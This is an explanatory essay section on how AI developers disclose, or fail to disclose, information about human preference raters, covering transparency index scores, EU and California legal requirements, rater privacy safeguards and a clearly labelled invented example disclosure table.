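By 2025 companies were publishing much less about raters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Three of these cover data that people create or label for the company: its main sources, the instructions given to workers, and their pay, location and protections. OpenAI scored zero on all three for its o3 model. The only relevant information in the *OpenAI Transparency Report* by Stanford CRFM, the index's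 research centre, is a general reference to data from users and "human trainers and researchers".

Google also scored zero on all three for Gemini 2.5. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company confirmed that it used human preference data and said its general policy is to pay above the local living wage. It withheld the sources of human data, arguing that detailed reporting could help attackers reconstruct or manipulate the training data.

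This argument is somewhat persuasive for vendors' names, because an attacker could apply for a job with a named vendor. An attacker who learned that the effective number of raters was low could also infer that bribing one person might be worthwhile. But a count of raters or an ICC reveals almost nothing about the content of the data, and a company that caps workloads risks little by publishing the cap.

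IBM earned all 12 points for data acquisition and AI21 Labs earned 11, while the average was under four. Readers can learn little about rater effects even from a full score, because no indicator covers the number of raters or their workloads, and a company can earn the point for workers' conditions by stating that it doesn't know them. The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but only nine indicators stayed the same, and the fall is partly due to a harder test.

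The 2026 documents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI described in the first section have the same gaps, and none gives the number of preference raters. A newsletter, *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, lists training data and methods among the details Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Opus 5. Anthropic disclosed more about the concentration of its raters in 2022 than any of the three companies does in these documents.

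### What the law requires

Neither of the two relevant rules in the EU's AI Act requires a company to tell the public how many preference raters it used, who they were or how it divided the work among them.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Penalties became possible on 2 August 2026, according to Wan and colleagues' timetable. The official template sorts data by source, such as public datasets, web crawling, users and other AI models. Preference data can appear in the summary, as it does in Google's, but the template has no field for the people who gave the preferences. Developers must also keep more detailed technical documentation, which regulators can request but the public can't see. A voluntary code of practice encourages developers to consider publishing some of it.

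Article 10 of the Act, on data governance, comes closer to addressing raters' work. It requires developers to manage annotation and labelling properly and to examine the data for possible biases. But it covers only high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot.

Article 10 also doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date is for sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. From December 2027, a company that trains a hiring tool on raters' preferences will have to consider whether its choice of raters introduces bias, but its records will go to regulators. The rule's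 reach is less clear if the company builds the tool on another developer's model, because that developer holds the preference data.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 law has required developers to publish summaries of their training datasets. The summaries must describe the types of labels in the data, but they don't have to describe the people who supplied them.

### Protecting raters

Outsiders need a stable code for each rater to estimate the variance between raters or check their effective number. But the code also links all of a person's judgements, so a colleague who recognises one of Marta's comparisons, perhaps because she once talked about it, can read the other 999. Publishing background traits increases the risk, since a combination of ordinary facts can single someone out. Two genders, six age bands, five ethnic groups, four levels of education and ten regions give 2,400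 combinations. In a pool of 300, many people would have a combination that no one else shares. Díaz and colleagues advise developers who publish such traits to take extra care to keep raters from being identified.

Replacing names with codes, or pseudonymisation, only partly protects raters' privacy. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, coded records are still personal data for a company that can link the codes to people. The law gives extra protection to data on ethnicity and political opinions, which are among the traits researchers most want to study. Codes should be random and different for each dataset, so that nobody can follow a rater from one release to the next. A code calculated from a worker's platform ID is weaker, because someone with a list of IDs may be able to repeat the calculation and identify the worker. Exact times can reveal a rater's routine, so the developer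 can instead publish the session number and each item's position in the session, which is enough to study fatigue.

Coarse categories reduce the risk further but can hide real differences. In the safety ratings that Homan and colleagues analysed, the estimated gap between women and men went in opposite directions among South Asian and East Asian raters. Combining the two groups into a single "Asian" category would have largely cancelled out the gaps.

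Under controlled access, approved researchers analyse the full records on the developer's computers and take away only the results. They can test small groups and combinations of traits without making the records public. But the developer decides who gets access and may refuse its critics. Publishing the approval criteria or having an outside body handle applications would help.

Publishing only variance estimates is the safest option for raters, but readers then have to trust the developer's model and choice of features. A developer that published the variance for length alone would hide a disagreement like the one over lists and prose in Community Alignment. Publishing averages can reveal individual raters' answers. If a developer publishes the averages for all 300 raters and for 299 of them, readers can work out the remaining person's answers by subtraction. A minimum group size of 20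 helps, provided that the developer also checks for this problem.

For most datasets, it works best for the developer to publish the judgements with random rater codes but no background traits, report results for sufficiently large groups, and let researchers link judgements to traits under controlled access. If the coded judgements could identify people, for instance because raters wrote prompts about their own lives, the judgements should be under controlled access too.

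Raters need to know all this before they start. CrowdWorkSheets includes a question about whether they can withdraw their data later. Allowing withdrawal conflicts with privacy, because the company can remove Marta's judgements only while it keeps the key that links her to her code, and destroying the key would protect her better. Withdrawal also doesn't remove her influence from a model the company has already trained.

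### A completed disclosure

The company, the dataset and all the figures below are invented, but the figures are consistent with one another, so a reader can recalculate the effective number of raters and the margin of error.

| Entry | Harbour Preferences, version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn what adults in the UK and Ireland like in everyday answers. Unsuitable for judging facts or safety. |
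| Size | 300 raters made 120,000 comparisons of 87,040 pairs in February and March 2026. Harbour used 99,000 for training. |
| Workload | 240 raters made 300 comparisons each and 60 made 800 each. In the training data, the busiest raters each have a 0.7% share, and the effective number of raters is 219. Nobody supplied more than 3% of any topic. |
| Assignment | Each rater judged 100 randomly assigned pairs. Other pairs went to whoever was available. Raters could not choose tasks, and skipped 1.2% of random pairs. |
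| Overlap and repeats | Everyone judged the same 40 pairs. Another 6,000 pairs went to three raters each. Each rater judged 30 pairs again after at least three days and made the same choice 78% of the time. Harbour left the 40 shared pairs and the repeats out of training. |
| Task | "Which answer would you rather receive?" The instructions, training materials and screenshots are attached. They did not change during collection. |
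| Recruitment | Two vendors found 410 applicants. Of these, 318 passed an attention test and 300 finished. The data excludes the 18 who left early. |
| Pay | £17 an hour, including training. Harbour did not reject work for unusual preferences. |
| Background and beliefs | UK 190, Ireland 110. Under 40: 180; 40 and over: 120. Before rating, 165 said they preferred thorough answers and 135 short ones. Nobody was over 70. |
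| Combining judgements | One training record per judgement, with no majority votes or weights. |
| Average taste for length | Raters chose the longer answer 56% of the time, plus or minus 1.4 points after allowing for differences between raters (ICC 0.04). |
| Variation in taste | Standard deviations in log-odds, with 95% intervals: longer answers 0.50 (0.45–0.55), lists 0.40 (0.36–0.44), warmth 0.30 (0.26–0.33). |
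| Group differences in taste for length | Older minus younger raters: 0.10 (−0.02 to 0.22). Those who said they preferred thorough answers minus the rest: 0.42 (0.31 to 0.53), which explains 17% of the variance in this taste. |
| Training controls | Harbour trained small models on sets of 120 raters, with three seeds each. Models trained on raters who preferred thorough and short answers differed by 31 words per answer, more than any of 20 random splits (2 to 14 words, p = 0.048). Models trained on older and younger raters differed by 6 words, and 8 random splits differed by at least as much (p = 0.43). |
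| Access and consent | The public file has random rater codes and no background traits. Approved researchers can link the two on Harbour's computers. Raters agreed to this in advance and can withdraw their records until the end of 2027. |
| Not tested | Larger models, languages other than English, and effects on topics that nobody rated. |
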